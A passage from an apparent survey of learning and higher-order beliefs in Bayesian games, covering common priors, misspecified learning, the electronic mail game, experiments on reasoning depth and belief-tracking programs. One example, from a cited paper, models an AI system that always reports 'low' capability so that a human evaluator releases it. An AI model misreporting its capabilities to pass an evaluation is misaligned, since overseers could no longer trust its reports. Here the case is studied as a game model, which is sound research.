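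Players who repeatedly face the same kind of situation can estimate the prior instead of guessing it. In *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, Tao and Xu (2026) studied players who know the form of the joint distribution of types but not its parameters. After each round, all players learn everyone's type and update their beliefs about the parameters. They may start from different priors, as long as they know each other's. Tao and Xu proved that the equilibrium strategies approach those the players would use if they knew the true distribution. They also bounded the remaining gap after any number of rounds, whereas comparable work on optimisation had only shown that such gaps eventually disappear.

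The entry example gives a rough idea of how much data a player might need. The firm should stay out, because 40% of incumbents are tough and entering pays only if fewer than a third are. If the firm relies on the share of tough incumbents among 100 past cases, it has a 9% chance of wrongly entering. With 400 cases, the chance is about 0.3%.

Players who are uncertain about the distribution also have more to compute. Tao and Xu's more detailed model keeps this uncertainty separate from uncertainty about who the rivals are this time, because a cautious player may dislike one more than the other. To evaluate an action, the player draws possible parameter values and then draws possible rivals for each value. With 1,000 draws at each level, that is a million cases. The simpler model merges both uncertainties into one distribution, so 1,000 draws are enough. The two models give different strategies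 at first, but the difference disappears as more rounds are played.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Players must learn each other's true costs after each round, but firms rarely publish these. The true distribution must also belong to the family the players consider. Finally, Tao and Xu's players care only about the current round, so they have no reason to mislead each other, unlike a soft incumbent that cuts prices to look tough.

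### Whether players should share a prior

Harsanyi's lottery requires a common prior. Albrecht and colleagues report, from a conversation with Reinhard Selten, that the early controversy over the model centred on the assumption that players know the true distribution of types from the start. A common prior need not be correct, since six bidders can all start from the same wrong distribution.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defended the common prior by arguing that people assign different probabilities to the same event only because they have different information. He counted experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup as information. On this view, two people with no information at all would assign the same probabilities. From this he concluded that rational Bayesian players will be in a broad kind of equilibrium that allows their actions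 to be correlated.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people have their own tastes but not their own probabilities. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, an observer infers both from one person's choices at a time, so the theory gives no reason to expect two people's probabilities to match. Morris thought that perhaps the most compelling objection to assuming a common prior was that apparently rational people publicly agree to disagree all the time, which Aumann's theorem shows people with a common prior could never do.

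In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), the economist Faruk Gul objected that the stage at which players supposedly hold the common prior makes no sense. He considered two readings of Aumann's model. On the first, the model is only a way of writing down what the players believe now, including their beliefs about each other. The earlier stage is then a fiction, and an assumption about what everybody believed at that stage is meaningless. On the second, the earlier stage is real, so the players must once have had probabilities for everything, including their own future actions. Gul called this second reading distinctively non-Bayesian.

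Aumann replied the same year. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, sums up his position as saying that common knowledge of rationality implies common priors, because rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. Morris and Gul had already rejected that premise, so the reply mostly restates the disagreement. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, answered Gul more directly by characterising versions of the assumption without any earlier stage. Current beliefs alone can reveal whether a common prior is possible, because players with a common prior could never have common knowledge that both expect to profit from a bet. The two firms without private information, which put the chance of strong demand at 70% and 20%, both expect to gain 0.25 if the first pays the second 0.45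 for a ticket that pays 1 if demand is strong.

Hanson concluded that rational people cannot keep different priors once they agree closely enough about where those priors came from. Suppose you are an optimist and your sister is a pessimist, and you both think a genetic accident caused the difference. If you also think the accident had nothing to do with how likely good outcomes are, you have no reason to trust your own prior over hers. People can still have different priors if each thinks their own came from a more reliable source.

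Without a common prior, a player in a six-player game must store six distributions instead of one to work out everyone's beliefs, and the other five players' priors may be hard to discover. But players can still compute best responses from their own priors, and *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues against the common claim that "anything can happen" without a common prior.

### A true type that is not on the list

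Suppose the firm considers only two possibilities, that the incumbent cuts prices with probability 0.9 or, if it is soft, 0.3, but the true probability is 0.6. The firm starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 for soft and sees cuts in 30 of 50 independent towns. Each cut divides the odds by 3 and each town without a cut multiplies them by 7, so the final odds are 1.5 × 7²⁰/3³⁰, or about 580 to 1 for soft. The firm is then almost certain that the incumbent cuts prices 30% of the time, even though it saw cuts in 60% of the towns.

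This happens because a player who applies Bayes's rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. In the long run the probability goes to the hypothesis closest to the truth, however far away that is. The right measure of distance is relative entropy. If the true probability of a cut is p and a hypothesis puts it at q, the relative entropy is

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

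Relative entropy measures how much evidence an average observation provides against a hypothesis, relative to the truth. With p = 0.6, it is 0.19 for the hypothesis of 0.3 and 0.31 for the hypothesis of 0.9, so each town adds about 0.12 on average to the natural logarithm of the odds for soft. Over 50 towns that comes to 5.96, which multiplies the odds by e^5.96, or about 388. The starting odds of 1.5 therefore rise to about 580.

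| True rate of cuts | Relative entropy of "0.3" | Relative entropy of "0.9" | Odds after 50 towns with cuts at exactly this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 580 to 1 for soft |
| 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.3 to 1 for soft |
| 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 330 to 1 for tough |

If the incumbent had cut prices in 34 towns instead of 30, the firm would be almost as sure of the opposite conclusion.

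The firm can detect the problem by checking how surprising the evidence is under each hypothesis separately. If the true rate were 0.3, the chance of 30 or more cuts in 50 towns would be about 1 in 94,000. If it were 0.9, the chance of 30 or fewer would be about 1 in 40 million. Both hypotheses fit the evidence very poorly, and the firm prefers one only because the other fits even worse.

Extending the list solves this example with little extra work. If the firm had given a third hypothesis of 0.6 a prior probability of just 1%, it would favour that hypothesis by about 250 to 1 after the 50 towns. It could also treat every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. It would then need to store only the numbers of cuts and non-cuts, and its estimate after 50 towns would be 0.596, give or take 0.07. However, this covers only incumbents who cut prices at a steady rate. An incumbent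 might instead follow any of endlessly many other rules, such as cutting only where the last challenger survived or only after two quiet months.

### How much of the truth a belief must contain

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, found a condition under which players who start with different beliefs learn to predict each other. Their theorem concerns a game that the same players repeat without end, and it has four premises:

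- Each player knows their own payoffs and always chooses a strategy that maximises their expected payoff, given their beliefs.
- Each player starts with probabilities over the complete strategies that the others might follow, and updates them by Bayes's rule.
- Everyone sees every action.
- Any event that has a positive chance of happening, given the strategies the players actually use, has a positive probability under each player's beliefs.

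The last premise is called absolute continuity. A player can meet it by giving some probability, however small, to the others' actual strategies. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. If all four premises hold, the players' forecasts of future play come arbitrarily close to the truth with probability one, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. The players need not share a common prior or know each other's payoffs.

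Relative entropy explains why a grain of truth is enough. If a player gives the opponent's actual strategy a probability of 0.01, then the player gives any history at least a hundredth of its true probability. The player's forecasting errors over the endless game, measured by relative entropy, therefore have an expected total of at most ln 100, or about 4.6. Forecasting a price cut with probability 0.3 when the true probability is 0.6 adds 0.19 to this total, so the player can make an error this large in at most 24 rounds on average. Halving the prior probability of the true strategy raises this limit by fewer than four rounds.

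Players learn only about what actually happens, so if nobody ever enters the market, a potential entrant may stay wrong forever about how the incumbent would respond. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. For example, a firm that treats all cutting rates as equally likely gives zero probability to a long-run rate of exactly 0.6. This violates the last premise, but if the true rate is 0.6, the firm's forecast for the next town still converges to it.

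### Opponents who are learning too

The grain of truth is easy to supply when the opponent never changes. Suppose instead that the incumbent acts soft in 25 towns and then starts acting tough. The evidence from those 25 towns favours soft, and the firm will typically need another 33 towns to get back to even odds. It can react faster by giving old evidence less weight. If the weight of each observation falls by 10% with every new town, the odds are even again after about eight towns. But then the firm never has more than about ten observations' worth of evidence, even about an incumbent that never changes. Albrecht also weighted evidence by its age in the program that played against visitors to the Royal Society.

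When both players learn, each one's strategy depends on what the other did, so each has to include strategies of that kind among their hypotheses. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows that this can be impossible. No forecasting method works against every opponent, because for any method there is an opponent who plays left whenever the method puts the probability of left at a half or less, and right otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least a half in every round. Players therefore have to limit themselves to a set of strategies they can learn to predict, and the question is whether a player who does this will also want to use a strategy from that set.

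Nachbar's example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the coins match while player 2 wins if they differ. Each player thinks the other may always play heads, always play tails, or toss a fair coin every round. These strategies are easy to recognise from observed play, and a player who expects to recognise them does best with a strategy that isn't on the list, such as always playing the best reply to the other's first move from the second round onwards. If both players do this, one of them loses every round after the first, whatever happened in the first. The loser has seen the winner change sides once, which rules out both constant strategies, and is therefore certain that the winner is tossing a coin.

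Adding the missing strategy to the list does not help, because the best response to the longer list is more complicated still. Nachbar proved this for any "neutral" list, roughly one that does not depend on the payoffs, treats the players alike, and includes trivial variants of its strategies. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some other games, no beliefs let both players learn to predict everything on such a list and also find their best strategy on it. The same holds in any game where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any other), if the players are impatient enough. Players can avoid this problem if their lists are tailored to each other from the start, but then something has coordinated them before they begin to learn. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is correct, but caution alone does not lead players to meet its last premise.

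*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) drops all restrictions on how the players learn. In its version of matching pennies, player A wins an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails, while player B wins a coke or a bag of chips if the coins differ. Each player knows how much they like each snack but not how much the other does.

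Suppose A expects B to play tails tomorrow and so decides to play tails. If B predicts A well, B will expect this and play heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. No pair of definite plans avoids this, so if both players predict well, at least one of them must be randomising. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. For B to randomise while believing that A will play heads with probability 0.127, B's payoffs from the four possible outcomes must satisfy one exact equation. By any given day only finitely many histories are possible, so B can have reached only finitely many predictions, each with its own equation. If B's payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the chance that they satisfy any of these equations is zero.

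This argument assumes that the players think only about the current day, but Foster and Young's theorem also covers patient players. It applies to two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the actions. Small independent random amounts change the payoffs once before play begins, and each player knows only the changes to their own payoffs. If the players are perfectly rational and learn only from observed actions, then with probability one at least one of them never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to equilibrium, however much memory or computing time they have. In any finite game whose payoffs have normally distributed private noise, the same failure happens with positive, though possibly small, probability.

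Bad predictions do not always lower a player's payoff. In ordinary matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin breaks even on average whatever the other does. Overall play may also look like equilibrium despite bad predictions. In a learning rule called fictitious play, each player assumes the opponent's past frequencies will continue and responds to them. In matching pennies, the frequencies of heads and tails then converge to the equilibrium's 50:50, even though neither player is randomising. An outside observer could predict these averages while the players keep mispredicting each other's next move.

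### Playing from a list of guesses

Someone designing a program to work with strangers usually cares about good payoffs, not equilibrium. Albrecht's method for this is Harsanyi–Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, named after Harsanyi and the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed a standard way of planning ahead. After every action, the program updates the probabilities of the types on its list. For each action it could take, it then adds the immediate payoff to the expected value of the best continuation, averaged over the types, and it chooses the action with the highest total. With two players and two actions each, looking five rounds ahead means considering 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of play, and looking ten rounds ahead means about a million.

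Albrecht and colleagues proved results for three ways of updating. If every player keeps one type and the program multiplies action probabilities, as in ordinary Bayesian updating, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies and the program's predictions become correct. Multiplying fails when players draw a new type in each round. An incumbent that is tough or soft with equal probability in each town cuts prices 60% of the time, so a program that multiplies will again become almost certain that it is soft. If the program adds the probabilities instead and starts from equal odds, its probability for tough ends up at about 0.56. The true share is 0.5, which the program would find exactly if the two types never took the same action. The third method keeps a probability for each combination of types, so the program can also detect correlation between the players' types.

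A program may do well even if all its types are wrong. Suppose tough and soft incumbents cut prices with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, but the firm thinks they are 0.85 and 0.35. After seeing one town, the firm will put the probability that the incumbent is tough at 0.62 if there was a price cut and 0.13 if there was none. The correct figures are 0.67 and 0.09. Both pairs lead to the same decisions, since the firm enters only when the probability is below 1/3.

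Albrecht and colleagues analysed this for tasks that end when the players reach a goal. They ranked a series of guarantees that the program will finish its task, and asked how the guessed types must relate to the true ones for each to hold. For the strongest guarantee, they used probabilistic bisimulation, a concept from computer science. Two processes are bisimilar if you can pair up their states so that paired states lead to paired states with the same probabilities. If the process the program expects is bisimilar to the real one, a form of optimality still holds. For example, a robot helping someone carry a table may be wrong about which side the person will walk on, as long as both sides give the same chance of reaching the door. A designer can check this condition in practice, but only by comparing the guesses with the true types, which the program does not know while it is playing.

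During play, the program can test its guesses against the actions it sees. For an incumbent with a constant rate of cuts, this is the calculation that gave 1 chance in 94,000. Testing is harder when a type's action probabilities change with the history, because the program then sees only one action from each set of probabilities. For this case, Albrecht and colleagues combine several statistical features of the observed actions into one score, and the program learns during the game what scores to expect if its guesses are right. If the actual score is too unlikely, it rejects the guesses. They tested the method on opponents with 2, 10 and 20 possible actions, some random and some adaptive, and found it accurate and quick to compute. They also proved that the test is correct in the limit of a long game.

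In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, each player acts on one hypothesis about what strategies the other players use, frequently tests it against the others' recent actions, and replaces it when it fails. The players are only almost rational, meaning that their strategies come within a small margin of the best reply. This margin removes the obstacle in the snack game, since a player can now randomise between two actions whose payoffs are close but not equal. Such players spend nearly all their time near an equilibrium, without any prior knowledge of each other's payoffs or strategies.

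## Beliefs about beliefs

The learning results above concern what a player believes about another player's behaviour. That behaviour depends on what the other player believes, including what they believe about the first player. Harsanyi designed his lottery to avoid this regress, but the lottery only hides it, because every type still implies a belief about the others' beliefs, a belief about their beliefs about beliefs, and so on. In many games a player can ignore all but the first few levels, but in some a doubt at the hundredth level changes what everybody does.

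### One type, endless beliefs

A belief hierarchy sets these beliefs out in order. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, define it for players who are uncertain about some fact θ, such as the costs of two firms:

- A first-level belief is a probability distribution over θ.
- A second-level belief is a distribution over θ and everyone's first-level beliefs.
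- A third-level belief is a distribution over θ and everyone's beliefs at the first two levels, and so on upwards.

The levels must also be coherent, so that a player who gives θ a probability of 0.8 at one level does not give it 0.6 at another.

In the example of the two firms, the four probabilities in the prior determine the whole infinite sequence of beliefs about beliefs. The prior probability is 0.4 that both firms have high costs, 0.4 that both have low costs and 0.1 for each mixed case. A firm with high costs therefore assigns probability 0.8 to its rival having high costs. A high-cost rival would assign 0.8 to the firm itself having high costs, and a low-cost rival would assign 0.2. At the second level, the firm believes with probability 0.8 that its rival assigns 0.8 and with probability 0.2 that its rival assigns 0.2, which gives an average of 0.68. The averages at the next two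 levels are 0.608 and 0.565, and they continue to fall towards 0.5, the prior probability of high costs.

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir in 1985, and Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel in 1993, proved that types can represent any coherent hierarchy of beliefs. They collected all the coherent hierarchies into one set, called the universal type space. Each hierarchy corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over θ and the other players' hierarchies. A hierarchy is therefore a type in Harsanyi's sense, because it is private to the player and determines the player's belief about the facts and everyone else's type. Smaller models, like the one with two firms, are subsets of this space as long as no two of their types have the same hierarchy.

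So a player never has to work through the recursion. To choose a price, the high-cost firm needs the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and the strategy of each type of rival. It does not use the third level of beliefs.

The saving disappears if the player cannot write down the type space. Suppose there are two players, θ is a single yes-or-no fact, and all probabilities are multiples of a tenth, so there are 11 possible first-level beliefs. A second-level belief assigns probabilities to the 22 combinations of the fact and the other player's first-level belief. There are about 44 million possible second-level beliefs and about 10⁷³ possible third-level beliefs. A modeller who writes down two types per firm excludes nearly all of these, including many that differ only slightly from the ones in the model. The excluded beliefs concern things that nobody can easily observe, such as what one firm thinks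 its rival thinks about the first firm's costs.

### Messages and common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge when the hierarchy contains no doubt about it at any level. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, illustrate the levels with an old puzzle. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see everyone's forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove they are muddy. If two children, Alice and Bob, are muddy, both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes the second time. With k muddy children, all k say yes at the kth question.

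When two or more children are muddy, they all knew what the father announced before he announced it. Without the announcement, however, they would never work out the answer. Alice can see mud on Bob, but for all she knows her own forehead is clean, in which case Bob sees no mud at all. So everyone knows that someone is muddy, but Alice does not know that Bob knows it. With k muddy children, the chain of "everyone knows that everyone knows" runs to k − 1 links before the father speaks, and the children need k. A public announcement supplies all the links at once. If he had instead taken each child aside and told them privately, it would not have helped. (People who repeatedly announce their probabilities to each other can come to agree by a similar mechanism.)

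Players who are not in the same room have to send messages, and each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge about what the others know. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with two generals camped on opposite hills. They win if they attack together, and either loses if he attacks alone. A messenger carries notes between them but may get lost or captured. General A writes "Let's attack at dawn". He won't attack unless he knows the note arrived, so B sends a confirmation. B won't attack unless he knows that A received the confirmation, so A must send one back.

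No number of delivered notes can guarantee a joint attack. If some number could, there would be a plan that needed the fewest. Whoever sends the last note in that plan attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so to guarantee a joint attack, the other general must attack even if it did not. The plan would therefore work without the last note, which contradicts the assumption that it needs the fewest. A plan with no notes cannot work either, because B would never hear of the attack.

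Halpern and Moses proved more generally that if messages may fail to arrive, independently of everything else, the only facts that can become common knowledge are those that would have become so without any messages. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. They add that a group gains common knowledge of a fact only if every member's information changes at the same instant, so strictly speaking no practical computer network can achieve it. Networks can achieve weaker versions, such as agreement within a known length of time. Computers can also safely act as if a fact were common knowledge, provided they never encounter anything that contradicts that assumption.

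### The electronic mail game

The generals insist on a guarantee, but the players Ariel Rubinstein studied in 1989 only want to do well on average, and their messages nearly always arrive. Weinstein and Yildiz give a version of his game in which two players each choose whether to attack, and a player who holds back always gets 0. On a good day, a joint attack gives each player 0.4, and a player who attacks alone gets −0.6. On a bad day, these payoffs fall to −0.4 and −1.4. The two kinds of day are equally likely. On a good day, attacking is worthwhile only if the other player attacks with probability above 0.6.

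Only player 1 sees what kind of day it is. If the day is good, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer. Player 2's computer confirms it, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. If each message fails with probability 1%, the computers send 100 messages on average on a good day. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent and received, then chooses an action.

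Player 1 holds back on a bad day. The rest follows by induction, one message at a time:

1. Player 2 has received nothing. Either the day is bad (probability 0.5) or it is good and the first message failed (0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005). The day is therefore bad with probability 0.5/0.505, or 99%, and player 2 holds back.
2. Player 1 knows the day is good but has received no reply. Either the first message failed (0.01) or it arrived and the reply failed (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first case has probability 0.01/0.0199, or 50.25%, and in that case player 2 has received nothing and holds back. Player 2 therefore attacks with probability at most 49.75%, which is less than the required 60%, so player 1 holds back.
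3. Player 2 has received one message, sent a reply and heard nothing more. With probability 50.25% the reply failed, which leaves player 1 in the position of step 2, holding back. Player 2 holds back as well.

The same argument applies at every later position. A player waiting for a confirmation thinks it slightly more likely that their own last message failed than that the confirmation did. If their message failed, the other player is in a position where the previous step has already ruled out attacking. So neither player ever attacks. After 100 messages, they still earn nothing, even though they know that the day is good, that the other knows it, and so on to about a hundred levels.

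The confirmations prevent the players from coordinating. If player 1's computer sent a single message and player 2's never replied, player 1 would be 99% sure that the message had arrived. Both could then attack on good days, and each would earn about 0.39 on average, nearly as much as if both could see what kind of day it was. Both holding back would also be an equilibrium. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* obtains a similar result with a mediator who informs both players on equal terms. If few enough messages fail, the players can coordinate with very few levels of knowledge, so how messages travel matters more than how many levels of knowledge they create.

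Even so, Rubinstein's result holds under some changes to his set-up. According to *Faulty Communication*, coordination still fails when messages have more realistic timing and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. It may also fail when players choose whether to communicate.

### When a distant doubt decides the outcome

Weinstein and Yildiz showed in 2007 that the e-mail game is one case of a general result. Their theorem uses rationalizable actions, which are those that survive repeated elimination. The first round removes every action that is not a best reply to any belief about what the others will do. Each later round removes every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the others' remaining actions, until no more can be removed. On a day that everyone knows to be good, both attacking and holding back survive, because each is a best reply for a player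 who expects the other to do the same.

Suppose a player is certain that the day is good but also certain that the other player believes it is superb. On a superb day, a joint attack has a payoff of 1.2 and a lone attack 0.2, so attacking is best whatever anyone else does. The other player will therefore attack, and the only sensible reply is to attack too. Only the player's second-level belief differs from before. The mistake can also be one level higher. A player may be certain that the day is good and that the other knows it, but think that the other wrongly expects them to believe it is superb. However many levels an observer checks, the mistake may be on the next one, and attacking will be the only rationalizable action. If the mistaken belief is that the day is bad instead of superb, the only rationalizable action is to hold back.

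The theorem extends this to other games. For any type, and any action that is rationalizable for it, there are other types with almost the same beliefs for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. It has four conditions:

- There are finitely many players and actions, and everyone acts once.
- For each action there is some possible value of θ at which it is strictly the best, whatever the others do. This is the richness condition.
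- The original type comes from a model with finitely many types.
- Two types count as close if their hierarchies agree, or nearly agree, up to some high level.

When a game has many equilibria, economists often use a stricter test, called a refinement, to pick one. Under these conditions, no refinement gives reliable predictions beyond those that hold for every rationalizable strategy, because an undetectable change in beliefs can make any other rationalizable strategy the only possible outcome. In *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, Weinstein and Yildiz extended the result to games that never end, provided that payoffs in the distant future matter little. In a repeated game, almost any outcome can then be the only one possible under some nearby beliefs, as long as it is feasible and gives each player at least what they could secure for themselves.

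The theorem also identifies games in which the upper levels of belief do no harm. If elimination leaves a type only one action, sufficiently small changes in its beliefs do not change that action. Weinstein and Yildiz cite a lemma of Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris that the actions surviving k rounds of elimination depend only on the first k levels of belief. If three rounds leave one action, the player can therefore compute it without considering the fourth level or any above it.

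Objections to the theorem mostly concern what should count as a small change. Atsushi Kajii and Morris required the prior probability of the original game to stay close to 1. The e-mail game fails this requirement, since half of all days are bad. Under their definition, some small change still forces both players to hold back on a good day, but no small change forces them to attack. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that this requirement suits real chance moves with known probabilities, but that in "genuine" incomplete information the prior probability of the original game has no meaning of its own. Other theorists define two types as close only if they behave alike. This removes the sudden jumps in behaviour, but an observer must know much more about beliefs before calling two types close.

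Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that the richness condition drops every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs, which he thinks is too demanding a test in many settings. Two firms in a price war, for example, may be unsure of each other's costs, but neither doubts that the other prefers more profit to less, so some actions could never be best for either of them. This is the most important objection for applied work, because the mistaken beliefs in the construction all lead back to a type for whom some odd action is best.

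### How many levels people use

If people's reasoning stops after two or three levels, a doubt at the hundredth level cannot affect them. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, measured where individual people stop, using games in which four players form a ring. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's, and player 4 has one action that is best whatever the others do. Each person made eight choices, one in each position in each of two games. The games differed only in player 4's payoffs, which changed player 4's best action.

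Player 4 needs only to be rational to respond to the change. Player 3 should also respond, but only if they believe that player 4 is rational. Player 2 must believe that player 3 is rational and that player 3 believes player 4 is rational, and player 1 needs one more level of belief. Kneeland assumed that someone who reasons only to a given depth chooses the same action in both games whenever the change lies beyond that depth. This assumption is considerably weaker than those behind other designs, and it let Kneeland infer each person's depth from the positions in which their choices changed.

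| Depth of reasoning | Share who reach at least this depth | Share who stop here |
|---|---|---|
| Not rational | | 7% |
| Rational | 93% | 22% |
| Also believe others are rational | 71% | 27% |
| Also believe others believe it | 44% | 22% |
| At least one level more | 22% | 22% |

The average is at least 2.3 levels, and probably a little more, because the games could not identify people who go beyond the fourth. The percentages depend partly on the payoffs, and considerably more people appear to stop early when the best replies lie in rows of the payoff table that contain zeros and have low totals.

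People may stop reasoning about others' beliefs because they can't go any further, or because they doubt that others will. In *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) ran an experiment to separate these explanations and found that limited ability did not explain where at least 60% of their subjects stopped. Someone who believes that others stop at two levels gains nothing from reasoning to a fifth. A program that plays against people may therefore need only about one level more than those people use.

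Stopping early can even be an advantage. In the e-mail game with 1% of messages failing, suppose that a player who thinks zero steps ahead attacks whenever they know the day is good. A player who thinks one step ahead makes the best reply to that, a player who thinks two steps ahead makes the best reply to one step, and so on. By the same calculation as before, each extra step makes one of the players wait for one more message:

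| Steps each player thinks ahead | Player 1 attacks after receiving | Player 2 attacks after receiving | Both attack on a good day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 messages | 1 message | 99% |
| 1 | 1 message | 1 message | 98% |
| 2 | 1 message | 2 messages | 97% |
| 3 | 2 messages | 2 messages | 96% |
| 100 | 50 messages | 51 messages | 36% |
| Without limit | never | never | 0% |

Two players who think three steps ahead attack together on 96% of good days, and on another 1% one of them attacks alone. Each slightly underestimates the other, expecting an opponent who thinks only two steps ahead, but this barely lowers their payoffs.

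### Programs that stop at a fixed depth

Program designers also cut the hierarchy short, as Zhang and Sandholm did for Fog of War chess. How much this saves depends on what the program stores at each level.

The fullest approach is the interactive POMDP, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of someone who acts repeatedly without seeing the whole situation. The interactive version adds the other players' beliefs to what the decision maker is uncertain about. At the bottom level of these nested beliefs, a player treats everyone else as part of the environment.

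Programs can track such beliefs with nested particle filters, where each particle holds a guess at the hidden facts and a guess at the other player's belief, which is itself a set of particles. With 100 particles in each set, a program that tracks only the facts stores 100 particles. Tracking the other player's belief about the facts as well takes 100 sets of 100, or 10,000 particles, and one more level takes a million. With two opponents, each particle needs a set for each of them, so the million becomes four million. To get the likelihoods, the program must also work out what the opponent would do under each guess. With one opponent, cutting each set to ten particles reduces the million to 1,000 but raises the typical error in estimating a probability of one half from 0.05 to 0.16.

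Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi save work in *On Markov Games Played by Bayesian and Boundedly-Rational Players* by making types coarse, an idea from the economist Willemien Kets. In their example, a robot and a human collect food together, and the human may be "robophobic", meaning that they get a lower payoff from food they load with the robot. The human has four possible types, but the robot can only distinguish two groups of them. Both types in one group are sure that the human is not robophobic, but they disagree about what the robot believes. A robot that is certain it faces this group has beliefs about the human's payoffs and about what the human believes about those payoffs, but none about what the human thinks the robot thinks, so the hierarchy of beliefs stops there.

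The robot can calculate its expected payoff only if both types in a group act alike, so the program considers only strategies in which they do. The restriction reduces the search, but some games then have no equilibrium. In a test where two devices share a communication channel for two rounds, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found three exact equilibria in which neither device randomises, compared with six for players with unlimited belief hierarchies.

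Run times rise steeply even at this single level of belief about beliefs, because the search grows exponentially with the number of players and rounds. Over five rounds with 36 combinations of types, the program found an equilibrium for two devices in 31 seconds. With 64 combinations it took more than a day. Merging types that behave alike reduced the 64 combinations to 25 and the time to 53 minutes. Solving five rounds for five devices, with a small error allowed, took just under four hours. Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi, in *Bayesian Markov Games with Explicit Finite-Level Types*, report that the best equilibrium in the two-device game matched the optimal plan that a different algorithm found for the two devices as a team.

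Computing an equilibrium may be unnecessary if the hierarchy has a bottom. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, extend multi-agent influence diagrams to players who have no common prior and may even disagree about which game they are playing. In their example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly, while the system thinks the human is testing whether it is too capable to release. They cut the hierarchy at three levels and solve it from the bottom:

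1. The system thinks that the human expects an honest report. In the game the system has in mind, the human gains 1 from releasing a weak system and loses 5 from releasing a strong one, so the human would release it after a report of "low".
2. The system wants the human to release it, so it always reports "low".
3. The human can in fact see the system's capabilities and foresees step 2, so the human releases the system only if the report is true.

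Each step requires solving a decision problem for one player, which is much easier than finding strategies that are best replies to each other. Foxabbott and colleagues also argue that Nash equilibrium is the wrong standard here, because it lets the system expect the human to act at random in a game that exists only in the system's beliefs.

However, the answer can depend on the initial guess. Nine in ten systems are weak. If the human in step 1 expected random reports, they would learn nothing from a report, and releasing the system would be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 whatever the report. The system would have no reason to report "low" instead of the truth.

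Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, let the program learn how deeply its opponents think. ("Theory of mind" is the psychologists' name for the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others.) The number of steps an opponent thinks ahead follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, and the program is uncertain about its average. It starts with two numbers, a and b, and estimates the average as a/b. After m rounds in which the opponent's play matched k₁, …, kₘ steps, the new estimate is

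(a + k₁ + … + kₘ) / (b + m).

If a = 3 and b = 2, the program initially expects 1.5 steps. After five rounds in which the opponent uses 2, 2, 3, 2 and 3 steps, its estimate is 15/7, or about 2.1. The update takes a few additions, but it requires the program to infer the number of steps from the opponent's action, which is impossible when two different numbers of steps lead to the same action.

The amount of computation needed for planning depends on which opponents the program assumes it will face. A program that reasons three steps ahead can assume that everyone else reasons exactly two steps ahead. It then solves about three planning problems at the start and none later. If it instead assumes a mixture of opponents who reason zero, one and two steps ahead, it must solve the problems again after each update, for a total of about 300 problems in a game of 100 rounds. In both cases the computation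 grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas with nested particle filters it multiplies at each level. It grows more slowly here because every player at a given depth has the same strategy and the program keeps no separate guesses about each one's beliefs.

Zhu and colleagues have published the framework without experiments. They also have to approximate the best reply to the mixture, since computing it exactly may be impossible for any algorithm. The program calculates each action's value against each kind of opponent and averages the results, as if it would learn the opponent's depth right after this move. It therefore never accepts a lower payoff now to find out what kind of opponent it faces.

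## The cost of computing an equilibrium

A program that cuts off the hierarchy of beliefs can compute its strategy one level at a time, starting from the bottom. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium has no bottom level, because every type's action must be a best reply to strategies that are also best replies. The work grows quickly with the number of types, and in some games even an approximate equilibrium seems infeasible to compute.

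### How types multiply strategies

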